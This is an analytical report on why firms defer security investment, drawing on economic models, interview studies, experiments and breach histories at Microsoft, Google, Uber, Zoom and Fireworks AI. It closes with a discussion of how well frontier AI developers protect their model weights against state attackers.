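| Repair cost now | Repair cost in a year | Chance of a breach in the year | Saved by waiting | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
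|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $15,000 | Wait |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $4,000 | $15,000 | Fix now |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 15% | $20,000 | $45,000 | Fix now |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 15% | $84,000 | $45,000 | Wait |

In the second row, AI has made the repair cheap, so the firm gains little by putting it off. In the third row, AI has helped only the attackers, and the firm should still act at once. In the last row, the firm expects next year's tools to do the repair for a fifth of the price, so it has a strong reason to wait, even though attackers are already three times as likely to get in. Its customers would often prefer it to pay the higher price today, because they bear losses that are not in the table.

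The row that applies depends on the kind of debt. Coding errors are moving quickly towards the second row, at least in firms with good tests. Design debts are moving more slowly because someone still has to decide who should have access to what, then change running systems without breaking them. If attackers speed up at the same rate for both, the gap between what AI can exploit and what it can cheaply repair will be wider for design debts.

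### Debts that no rewrite reaches

Much security debt lies outside the code. If all twenty people in a young firm have administrator rights, the founder can revoke those rights in an afternoon. Once the firm has two thousand people, whole departments rely on that access, and managers must persuade them to work differently while new recruits are still learning the old way from colleagues. Better software can enforce the new rule, but the firm must still work out who really needs an exception.

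Security weaknesses that depend on contracts can be slow to fix. A firm that gave a supplier remote access to its systems under a three-year agreement may have to wait for the renewal or pay to change the terms, and it cannot rewrite the supplier's software. Weaknesses in buildings and hardware take longest to fix. A company that has filled a shared data centre with machines can't add walls, guards or separate power through a software change, and it may have to wait for the next generation of chips if the ones it bought lack a security feature. These repairs take months or years however much the firm is willing to spend, so a firm that waits until the threat is plain may not have time to make them.

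## What founders and managers say and do: interviews, surveys and experiments

A firm can start slow repairs in time only if someone there sees the need and can get the money. The investment models assume that a manager weighs the cost of a repair against the expected loss. When researchers have asked founders, developers and security chiefs how they decide, few have described making that comparison.

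### Start-ups wait to be asked

Keküllüoğlu and Acar (2022), in *We are a startup to the core*, studied 16 developers and founders at Turkish software start-ups. Nine of the 16 firms had ten employees or fewer. Keküllüoğlu, who had worked in that industry, interviewed the participants between August and November 2021, for 53 minutes on average. She did not bring up security until late in the interview, so that anyone who cared about it could raise it first.

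When asked what mattered most in their work, the developers named solving a real problem, pleasing users and writing maintainable code, but rarely mentioned security. One technical chief put speed ahead of testing because requests change so fast that a test written today may be irrelevant tomorrow. That is a fair reason to delay while the firm is still likely to throw the code away. All 16 firms used third-party code libraries, but only two developers considered security when choosing them. In Veracode's data, third-party code accounts for most of the most dangerous security debt.

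One participant said that start-ups begin without security and add it when customers or regulators demand it. Keküllüoğlu and Acar similarly concluded that small teams with little money concentrate on a working product, and that security gains priority once the firm has a solid customer base or has to obey a law. Participants often mentioned Turkey's data protection law, five of them before the interviewer asked about security or privacy. One firm's chief executive tells customers about consulting a lawyer before talking to the developers.

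Some developers thought security was somebody else's job. One said it was largely the customer's responsibility, because the software sat behind the customer's own firewall. Another said a business partner had to secure its own servers, so this didn't concern the start-up. A business customer may be better placed to protect its own network, but a developer who thinks this way leaves the customer's losses out of decisions about security, as the theory of externalities predicts.

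The study has limits. Twelve of the 16 participants came through Upwork, a freelancing website, and most were employees who did not set the budget. People also tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true level of neglect may be higher than they reported.

Studies from other countries have similar findings. Keküllüoğlu and Acar cite research showing that developers of internet-connected devices in China did not make security a priority, and that smaller makers of phone apps in the United States were less conscious of privacy than bigger ones. In an exception, 140 developers surveyed at Brazilian start-ups rated security as an important quality, though rating it as important takes less effort than working on it. For *The current state of security*, Langstrof and Sabau (2024) interviewed people at 20 companies in the German software industry and found a growing focus on security,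 although the companies often had not made it part of their formal processes.

Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 28 engineers and security specialists at 25 companies about what leads developers to adopt secure practices. They note that security is often not a concern until an employer or users require it. One specialist said that some firms would sacrifice security and pay contractual penalties if that was better for the business. Only five of the companies had fewer than about 100 employees, so the findings apply more to established firms than to start-ups.

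How soon a start-up needs security probably depends more on who its customers are than on how many it has. Venture in Security's *How startups work*, a practitioner's guide, argues that security is not urgent until a firm has something worth protecting, and that firms selling to large companies reach that point sooner. This is one writer's opinion, but the lemons problem would lead us to expect the same.

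Investors could also demand better security, since they own much of what a breach would destroy, but most do not, according to Dark Reading's *When Startup Founders Should Start Thinking About Cybersecurity*. The article is weak evidence because it draws on a conference panel, but the claim is plausible. A venture fund earns most of its return from a few big successes and has little reason to slow down every company it owns. Little published research examines whether poor security lowers a start-up's valuation or the price a buyer pays for it, so founders have no good basis for predicting whether security debt will reduce what they receive from a sale.

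### Small budgets that stay small

*Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a review of research on small and medium-sized firms, found 53 studies that discussed under-investment or a shortage of resources. Only two of them measured how much the firms spent, so the consensus rests mostly on what people told researchers. One British study found that security spending did not rise with company size and never exceeded £10,000 a year. In the Gordon-Loeb model, the best budget rises as a firm has more to lose, so a growing firm that keeps the same small budget falls further below the best level each year.

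Managers of larger firms seem to care more about security. *Remapping cybersecurity competences in a small nation state* asked executives to rate its importance from 1 (most important) to 5. The average was 3.3 among the smallest companies, of which there were only 13, and 1.9 among the largest, falling steadily in between. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States, and also found that larger and high-tech firms were more proactive. The managers blamed limited resources, a shortage of skilled people and resistance within the firm. These surveys don't settle whether small firms spend little because they have little to lose, which would make low spending optimal in the models, or because they misjudge the risk.

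### How large firms set budgets

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers, the managers in charge of a company's security. Most worked for large organisations in health care, finance, retail or government. Very few calculated a return on security spending, and a health-care security chief called return on investment a fallacy in security. Another executive avoided telling the board that there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach within five years, because that kind of argument does not persuade executives. The Gordon-Loeb model requires this kind of estimate.

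The executives ranked the methods they used to set priorities. Industry best practice and frameworks ranked highest. A framework is a structured list of risks and controls, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency. Past attacks on the executive's own firm came third and calculated measures fourth. Most executives who chose calculated measures put them last of their three choices.

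Frameworks helped win funding because they let a board see where the firm stood and what the next step would cost. They did not always guide what security teams worked on. One security chief's team routinely ignored the ten biggest risks on its framework's list and worked on the eleventh, which it believed was the most serious. Moore and colleagues wondered whether such tools shape managers' beliefs about risk or merely support them.

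Outside government, 88% of the executives said their security budget had grown. Most of those asked about management's support attributed it to press coverage of breaches, especially one at the health insurer Anthem. Five executives felt that senior management did not support them enough. Their firms had had no recent trouble and saw no need to go beyond what regulators required. When management resisted a request, it was often because it doubted that the security team could hire enough people to carry out the plan.

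Few of the executives at large firms listed customers' requirements among their main reasons to invest. They named compliance and perceived risk reduction instead. This is probably because a patient or a shopper has no way to check a hospital's or a retailer's security, whereas a start-up's business customers can refuse to sign a contract.

Of the executives, 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, but only 7% thought so of their peers. Both views could be accurate if the firms in the sample were better than average, which is possible because IBM, the study's sponsor, found most of the participants. It is at least as likely that the executives flattered their own firms. Slightly more than half said their firm spends too little, but this is poor evidence of under-investment because security chiefs gain from bigger budgets. *Measuring the performance of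 investments in information security startups* cites a 2018 study by Gordon and colleagues, which did conclude that private firms under-invest. That study also found that firms spend more when they regard security as a competitive advantage.

Small firms may not react to breaches as large ones do. The review of small-firm research found no study that reported a substantial rise in security budgets after an attack. The security chief of a large retailer told Moore and colleagues that management had been willing to spend heavily after a well-publicised breach there. Small firms may have no money left for security after an attack, but so few researchers had measured their spending that they could easily have missed an increase.

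### When success looks like nothing

Managers depend on news and frameworks partly because the results of their own work are hard to see. A year without incidents can result from good security or from bad security and good luck. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, points out that a company that detects no attacks has little motivation to invest, and that managers often do not stay long.

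Suppose a careful manager spends $500,000 a year on security, which cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million breach from 10% to 2%. This saves the firm an expected $800,000 a year, so the spending is worthwhile. A careless manager spends nothing. If both stay for three years, the careless one has a 73% chance of leaving with no breach and profits $1.5 million higher.

A board would struggle to tell a careful manager from a careless one. If it started with no idea which kind it had, five years without a breach would raise its estimate that the manager was careful only from 50% to 60%. A breach is much more informative, and one in the first year would lower the estimate from 50% to 17%. But a board that then judged the manager careless would be wrong about one time in six, and the money would already be gone.

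Few boards can judge security work well by asking questions. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study, found that directors without security expertise often ask how things are going, or whether something in the news could happen to their company. Some rely on the security chief to explain how they should supervise security, so the person under review helps set the standard. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), security chiefs, directors and regulators stressed that cyber risk belongs in strategic decisions, but a board can agree with that and still be unable to judge the work.

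One remedy is to judge managers by measures that change every month. A government security chief told Moore and colleagues about a peer who graded each division on 20 criteria, such as how quickly it installed patches. Divisions soon competed for better grades. Another executive ran a nine-month code-testing programme and concluded that finding faults early had saved $1 million to $2 million. The executive thought this was the first security return that would convince business managers. The estimate covers avoided repair costs rather than avoided breaches, and it depends on how much more a late repair costs, which is disputed.

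Start-ups can also pay for a test that gives them evidence about their security before an attack. Canada subsidises 24 hours of such testing, and a tester told Larios-Vargas and colleagues that even a test this short shows founders where their process is going wrong.

### What people do in experiments

Experiments let researchers observe people's choices directly, rather than rely on what they say in interviews. Jalali built a computer game in which players ran a company for five simulated years. Each year they could put up to 5% of the IT budget into each of prevention, detection and response, and the defences took time to build. Five attacks struck during the game, and losing four of the company's 100 systems cut profit by 20%. In the first level the attacks came at fixed times, and in the second their timing and size were random.

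The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience and 29 master's students with none. Over 1,479 completed runs, the professionals did not earn significantly more than the students in either level. Jalali concluded that experience had not taught them to invest early. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also used each player's best run, which gave the students more chances of a lucky score, because the typical student made 12 attempts at each level and the typical professional about nine.

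Jalali also reports that only the professionals improved significantly with practice. The correlation between the number of runs and the best score was 0.35 and 0.32 in the two levels for professionals, and 0.39 and 0.34 for students. The students' correlations were not significant because their group was smaller. The similar correlations give some support to using students in place of executives in research, at least for a game like this one.

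Attacks were certain in the game, so early spending was profitable by design. The game shows that many people fail to invest early when they should, but not how often real firms should invest early.

*Threats & Trade-offs* (Stsiampkouskaya, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a start-up's position more closely, using a board game that 32 students at a British university played in seven teams. Each team ran a digital health company and divided its money between security, product development and finding customers. A round ended when the team drew one of 13 attack cards. Once the company had six customers, the price of any defences it had not yet bought doubled.

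Some teams invested early. Others bought whatever would have stopped the last attack, which the researchers call recency bias. This was partly reasonable, because nobody had told the players which attacks were in the deck, so they learned something from each card. But each card went back into the deck, so the last attack was no more likely than any other to come up next. One team turned down a protection because it had been lucky so far and had never needed it.

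After the game, one student said that in real life they would look for customers first, because attackers gain little from a firm that has none. The researchers suggest that this may reflect optimism bias or a lack of awareness, and cite a survey in which 11% of British businesses had suffered cybercrime within a year. But players faced an attack in every round, and at a rate of 11% a year the student's reasoning is close to the rational case for waiting.

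Other experiments tested where people put their defences. *BASCPS* (2020) gave 145 students at Purdue University 24 units of defence to spread over the links of a network, and showed them the result after each of ten rounds. *Morshed* (2020), which describes what appears to be the same experiment, reports that students earned $5 plus $7.50 per network if they had protected the target in a randomly chosen round. On average, they learned to put more units on the critical link as the rounds went by. Because the number of units was fixed, the experiment could not test for under-investment. Few managers get to repeat a decision ten times in quick succession and see the result immediately.

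The clearest evidence that people react to the last loss comes from a game about livestock disease. In *Decision-making in Livestock Biosecurity Practices amidst Environmental and Social Uncertainty* (2018), players spent more on protection after an infection, then gradually cut back. They also spent more when they were unsure what other people would do, but less when they were unsure about the disease. The paper offers wishful thinking as one explanation for the lower spending. A founder who doesn't know whether criminals are interested in the firm is in much the same position as players who were unsure about the disease.

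A jump in spending after a loss can make sense, because the firm may have learned from the attack that somebody wants its data. The slow decline afterwards is harder to justify, because a month without an attack is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

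## Company histories: Microsoft, Google, Uber, Zoom and Fireworks AI

Company histories make it possible to study one decision over years, rather than over the few rounds of an experiment. Microsoft, Google, Uber, Zoom and Fireworks AI all had public security failures while they were growing, and each then had to make hurried repairs. They differ in how fast they were growing, how much they could afford, and how clear it is that they had put security off.

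### Microsoft: two months without new features

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself between machines), infected about 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours through IIS, the web server that Microsoft supplied with Windows. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, so many owners of infected machines did not know they were running a web server. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Microsoft had delayed disabling features that most customers never used and searching old code for flaws.

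By then Microsoft was no longer racing rivals for the PC market. Its revenue had grown about 10% in the year to June 2001, to $25 billion. But its web server, IIS, competed with Apache, which was free. In September 2001 Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, told firms hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. In February and March the Windows division stopped adding features, and some 8,500 people took security training and then reviewed existing code.

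Microsoft put the cost of the halt at about $100 million. For 8,500 people over two months, that is an annual rate of roughly $70,000 each, so the figure probably covers little more than wages. It leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by releasing its next server system later.

The halt did not finish the security work Microsoft had put off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the reviewers had missed and that was still in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through the review. Microsoft then took engineers off the next version of Windows to build a free security update for Windows XP, which appeared in August 2004 and turned on a firewall for everyone who installed it. The full cost of the repairs was therefore well above $100 million, though nobody outside Microsoft knows by how much.

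Most of the harm fell outside Microsoft. Computer Economics, a research firm, estimated that Code Red alone cost its victims $2.6 billion, or 26 times the cost of the halt, though such estimates are rough. In Microsoft's defense, it had released a patch a month before the worm struck, but the victims had not installed it, which is the weakness of selling first and fixing later. Microsoft's growth did not suffer, with revenue rising about 12% in the year to June 2002, which included the halt, and 13% in the next. But most of its customers had nowhere else to go, so its experience offers little reassurance to a start-up.

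### Google: a theft by a state

Google announced in January 2010 that intruders in China had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. It had found the attack in mid-December, and said that at least twenty other large companies had also been targets. The intruders had also tried to read the e-mail of Chinese human rights activists. China's government denied involvement. The New York Times later reported that the stolen material included source code for the system that checked Google users' passwords.

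Google had not clearly deferred security investment. Like nearly every large company at the time, it gave anyone on its internal network, whether in an office or connected from home, far more access than someone outside. This left it with the weakness of any flat network.

In 2011 Google began BeyondCorp, a project that spent years removing the security perimeter around its internal network instead of strengthening it. Engineers first built an inventory of every device the company managed and gave each one a digital certificate. They then put a checkpoint in front of each internal application to check, on every request, whether that person could use it on that device. An employee in the office then had no more access than one in a café. The slow part was finding out which programs still relied on the old network. Google recorded its staff's traffic, worked out what the new rules would have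 blocked, fixed those programs, and moved employees to the new system in groups. This work grows with the number of connections between systems, and Google was doing it with tens of thousands of employees.

Google never published the cost, but it could afford it, with revenue of $24 billion in 2009 that rose 24% the next year. Its search business in mainland China shrank because it decided to stop censoring results there, not because of the theft.

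The investment models assume that a firm must guess its chance of being attacked. Google in effect learned in one month that a foreign state was willing to devote skilled people's time to attacking it, and it permanently changed its security spending. It learned this too late to protect its source code, which the thieves still had. Frontier AI developers have reason to study this case more closely than the other four, because their most valuable asset is also a file that thieves can copy.

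### Uber: the same mistake twice

In May 2014 an intruder used a key to open an Uber database with the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, found that an Uber engineer had posted the key on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Uber noticed the breach four months after it happened. Reuters (2015) reported that a driver had sued for more than $5 million, complaining that the company had then taken about five months to tell anyone.

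Uber had already been breached once through a key left in its code. In October 2016, according to MacRumors (2017), two hackers got into a private GitHub area that Uber's engineers used, found credentials there, and used them to open an archive in Uber's cloud storage. They took the data of 50 million riders and 7 million drivers. Uber was by then handling about $20 billion of fares a year and losing billions in a price war. In the models, a firm in this position has the most reason to defer security. Its growing store of records also makes the delay most dangerous for everybody else.

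Uber then concealed the breach. When the hackers e-mailed to ask for money, the company paid them $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. Fortune (2017) reported that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, learned of the breach in November 2016, while Uber was negotiating with the FTC over its handling of customer data. A board committee concluded that Kalanick had not been involved in the decision to conceal it. New management disclosed the breach a year later.

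In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all fifty states and the District of Columbia. The states' main complaint was that it had broken laws requiring firms to notify victims, so the settlement is a better measure of the cost of concealing a breach than of the cost of weak security. It came to $2.60 for each person whose data the hackers took. At the $248 a record that Wysopal used in his model of security debt, the same breach would have cost $14.1 billion. Some states paid each affected driver $100 from the settlement, while riders, who were most of the victims, received only an apology.

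Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief in 2016, was convicted in 2022 of obstruction of justice and misprision (concealing a crime). The maximum sentences were five and three years respectively, according to The Hacker News, but the judge gave him probation. The conviction changes a security chief's incentives far more than $148 million changes those of a company of Uber's size.

It is impossible to tell whether the breach slowed Uber's growth. In the weeks after the disclosure, the Japanese investor SoftBank bought shares at a price that valued Uber at about $48 billion, some 30% below its previous valuation. But in 2017 Uber had also faced scandals over harassment and evasion of regulators, fought a lawsuit about stolen self-driving technology, and lost its chief executive. Its revenue rose by about 40% in 2018.

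### Zoom: twenty times as many users in three months

Zoom's daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic had closed offices and schools. The company had designed the product for businesses with IT departments, which could choose the settings and manage who joined. Teachers and families had no such help, and strangers began to enter their meetings and shout abuse.

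Researchers and reporters meanwhile found older problems. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented the company from listening to meetings, but it held the keys. Its iPhone app had been sending data about users' devices to Facebook. In 2019 a researcher had shown that Zoom left a hidden program on Apple computers that bypassed a browser safety prompt and could let a website turn on the camera. These problems look much more like deferred work than the default settings do, since defaults that suit a company with an IT department are reasonable until the customers change. The encryption claim looks like something worse than deferred work.

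New York City's schools told teachers to stop using Zoom, and several state attorneys general began asking questions. On 1 April 2020 the chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that Zoom would build no new features for 90 days and that all its engineers would work on safety and privacy. The company turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default within days and strengthened its encryption within weeks. Real end-to-end encryption required a design change and took until October, well after the 90 days had ended.

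If the firm in the Gordon-Loeb example had twenty times as much to lose, all else equal, its best security budget would rise about sixfold, from $0.67 million to $4.1 million. By this model, Zoom may have been spending sensibly in December and far too little by March. Budgets rarely adjust that fast, so a firm that might face such a jump has a reason to buy some protection in advance.

Zoom did not disclose what the freeze cost. It spent about $164 million on research and development that year, so a quarter of that, or $41 million, is a reasonable guess at the cost of the engineers' time. The larger costs came afterwards. In November 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of misleading users about encryption for years. The settlement order required a security programme with outside assessments every two years, much as an earlier order had for Twitter, but imposed no fine. Two of the five commissioners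 voted against it, partly because it gave users nothing. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action by its users, most of whom could claim $15 or $25.

Zoom's growth did not visibly suffer. The freeze covered two-thirds of the quarter from May to July 2020, and revenue that quarter was more than four times what it had been a year before. This is weak evidence that a feature freeze does little harm to growth, because people who could not meet in person were going to use Zoom with or without new features. Still, it shows that putting security ahead of features can hurt a company much less than founders fear when the product already does what customers want.

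### Fireworks AI: two breaches in a month

Former Meta engineers founded Fireworks in 2022. It runs AI models for other companies, which send it text and get the models' answers back. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) reported in July that revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, five times the level of a year earlier. The company's valuation had risen to $17.5 billion from $4 billion the previous October. Of the other four firms, only Zoom was growing at a comparable rate when its security problems emerged.

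On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on the companies' own notices. The intruder had reached stored settings that included customers' API keys, the codes that let one program log in to another. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or data. A month later, after an outside investigation, it reported that the intruder had also taken account and billing information and, for a few customers, datasets and incomplete model weights. In a second breach, attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, and on 24 October they used it to reach those machines and more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar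 with the matter who put the number of stolen files in the tens of thousands.

Fireworks links the attacks to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google investigators, who describe victims of this trade running up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and as much as $1 million before they cut the thieves off. A company that has grown by selling access to models is an obvious target for people who sell the same thing more cheaply. Fireworks also holds keys to its customers' systems, where much of the known harm happened.

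Uber was one of those customers. An intruder used the supplier's credentials to read Uber data in the cloud. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that the breach affected 149,346 people. The data included their addresses, dates of birth and images of their licences.

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding assistant. The attacker used the key and found that some records contained other credentials, which Cursor had not removed. On 29 October the attacker used one of these to plant a fake version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about eleven hours. The extension was meant to give the attacker access to the machines of those who installed it. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*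 (Rojas, 2026) reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor* (2026) adds that the intruders reached several of Cursor's internal systems and some customer data.

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had to revise its account of the incident as Fireworks revised its own. According to the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that the attackers had taken a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. Notion found transcripts of users' chats with its AI assistant in the stolen files and on 9 November wrote to the affected customers, fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label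 showing who wrote them, but people do paste passwords and names into chats.

Nothing published shows that Fireworks AI grew too fast to look after its security. The company has not explained how the first credentials were stolen, and no regulator or court has described what security measures it had taken beforehand. Its second breach began at a supplier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, cites the security firm Wiz for a wave of attacks on AI development platforms that October, so a careful company might have been hit as well. David notes that none of the public statements confirm that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

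Fireworks' reported retention of chats is the detail that comes closest to deferred work. Cornelißen quotes Notion's statement that Fireworks had kept data from the services Notion used, although its contract said it would keep none. Deleting data reliably is the kind of job a busy firm leaves half done. But *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports Fireworks' position that its inference service stores nothing by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. The two companies may be talking about different products, since Notion also used Fireworks to sort chats into categories. Until one of them explains, this could be a shortcut, a misconfigured setting or a disagreement about what the contract covered.

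The customers made choices too. David reports that Uber's alerts never fired, even though Uber had built the cloud environment for this supplier. Cursor had left live credentials in records that an outside firm could open. These customers could have limited what they entrusted to their partner, a cheaper option than the connected firms had in Kunreuther and Heal's model.

Fireworks has replaced the affected credentials, cut back permissions and isolated parts of its network. 杨 also lists features it temporarily switched off, including batch processing and the tools for uploading and downloading customer datasets. Fireworks has not published a cost. Uber and Notion cut connections to it, but Claims Journal reported on 10 November that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, about double July's figure. The talks may have begun before investors knew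 how far the breaches went, and two months is too short to see whether customers leave.

The 149,346 people in Uber's files can't take their business away from Fireworks, because they were never its customers. If each lost $20, the invented figure used earlier for a stolen record, their losses would total about $3 million, roughly one day of Fireworks' revenue.

### What the firms paid, against what they earned

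Three of the five histories include a published sum. The table sets each against the company's revenue in the year it paid.

| Firm | Sum | What it was for | Revenue that year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $100m | Halt to Windows development, 2002 | $28.4bn | 0.4% |
| Uber | $148m | Settlement with US states, 2018 | $11.3bn | 1.3% |
| Zoom | $85m | Settlement with users, 2021 | $4.1bn | 2.1% |

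The ranking means little because these are different kinds of cost. Microsoft's money paid for repairs, while Uber's and Zoom's paid for past conduct and fixed nothing. Romanosky found that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of revenue. Uber's and Zoom's payments were three to five times that share, as would be expected of such well-known cases. Even so, neither payment was large enough to make a founder who had won a market by moving quickly regret doing so.

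### The firms that leave no story

Because of how such cases are selected for telling, these five histories are weak evidence that deferring security leads to breaches. For the same reason, the continued growth of all five firms is weak evidence that breaches matter little.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 young firms, 800 defer security investment and 200 invest early. One in ten of each group grows large, which gives 80 large deferrers and 20 large early investors. A serious breach then hits 10% of the large deferrers and 5% of the large early investors, so eight of the nine firms in the news had deferred. The news coverage leaves out the 72 deferrers that grew large without a breach and the 720 that never grew large. If early investment had no effect and 10% of both large groups were breached, eight of the ten firms in the news would still be deferrers, because most firms defer.

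Hindsight makes this worse. Veracode's scans showed that most organisations carry old, known flaws, so an investigator will nearly always find some neglected work to blame after a breach. Nobody looks for the same neglected work at a firm that had no breach.

Microsoft, Google, Uber and Zoom are well known because they kept growing, so their histories make breaches look more survivable than they are. Code Spaces, a small company that stored programmers' code, closed in June 2014 after an intruder got into its cloud account and deleted most of its data and backups. It is little known outside the security field. Many more start-ups must have closed for ordinary reasons, with an unsecured database that no one ever attacked, and they were probably right to put off the security work. To find out how often deferral is the right decision, a researcher would have to choose a group of young firms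 before their fates were known, record which security measures each had skipped, and track what happened to them.

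## Whether the incentives differ for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are young firms whose fates are not yet known. There is no public evidence that a rival or a foreign state holds a stolen copy of a leading model, and some developers have said which attackers their defences are meant to stop. Frontier developers have far more money and far more to lose than the start-ups in the earlier sections, but the worst harm from a theft could fall on people who never dealt with them.

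### RAND's five levels

In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each describes the attacker a developer's protections should stop. A developer's level therefore depends on results, and spending more doesn't by itself raise it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources the attacker puts into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
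| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

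The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4, but the change in methods matters more. A state can intercept communications, get an agent hired and protect its hackers from prosecution. RAND counted 38 ways to reach a model's weights. A firm that blocks most of them may stop every criminal gang and still lose its weights to a state that uses one of the rest. The returns to spending against states may therefore follow Hausken's S-shaped curve, on which a firm should spend either a lot or nothing.

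AI may also make RAND's security levels less distinct, because RAND defined them partly by how many people an attacker can assign. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations that Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes. If ten criminals with AI agents can do the work of a hundred people, a developer that stays at SL3 becomes less safe each year.

RAND thought in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly, developers would have to start investing immediately to be secure in time, because changes to buildings, hardware and staff access are slow.

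### At or just below level 3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two developers protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

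Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. An outside assessor can miss both undisclosed defences and weaknesses known only to insiders, so without internal access the rating is less certain and could be too high or too low.

Anthropic's own account supports much of the rating. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that combine several previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them. A company has little reason to understate its own defences in public,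 so this admission is better evidence than the leaked rating.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers in general at roughly SL3. There is less public evidence about Google, Meta and the other large developers than about OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From a commitment to a recommendation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote for itself in 2023, requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The policy's main security standard, ASL-3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state controls them (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic published the revision and called it minor. Still, narrowing a standard is the easiest way to meet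 it on time, and a developer under pressure to release a model will be tempted to do so.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with the industry-wide safety recommendations, followed by a roadmap for Anthropic's own work, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the recommendations name SL4 and ask for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. ASL-3 safeguards continue to apply to Anthropic's own models.

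Anthropic treats SL4 as a level that developers should reach together, and has not committed to reaching it alone. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of connected firms, recommending protection is enough only if each firm would buy it once the others had. Developers probably would not adopt SL4 even if their rivals had, because strict controls would still slow them down and much of the benefit would go to the public.

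### Ten controls and their gaps

The August report lists ten controls on Anthropic's model weights, including two-person approval for any access, hourly logins for powerful accounts, and limits on how much data can leave the company's network. Some match a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, which also included fake weights as bait for intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices.

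Limiting outgoing data is a cheap way to protect model weights because they make a very large file. Suppose they take up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the network lets out only ten megabits a second, copying takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. The limit would not stop a spy from e-mailing a secret that fits on a few pages, such as a discovery about how to break encryption. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption.

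Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Keeping weaknesses secret is sensible because attackers also read risk reports, but customers and investors then cannot tell a strong programme from a weak one.

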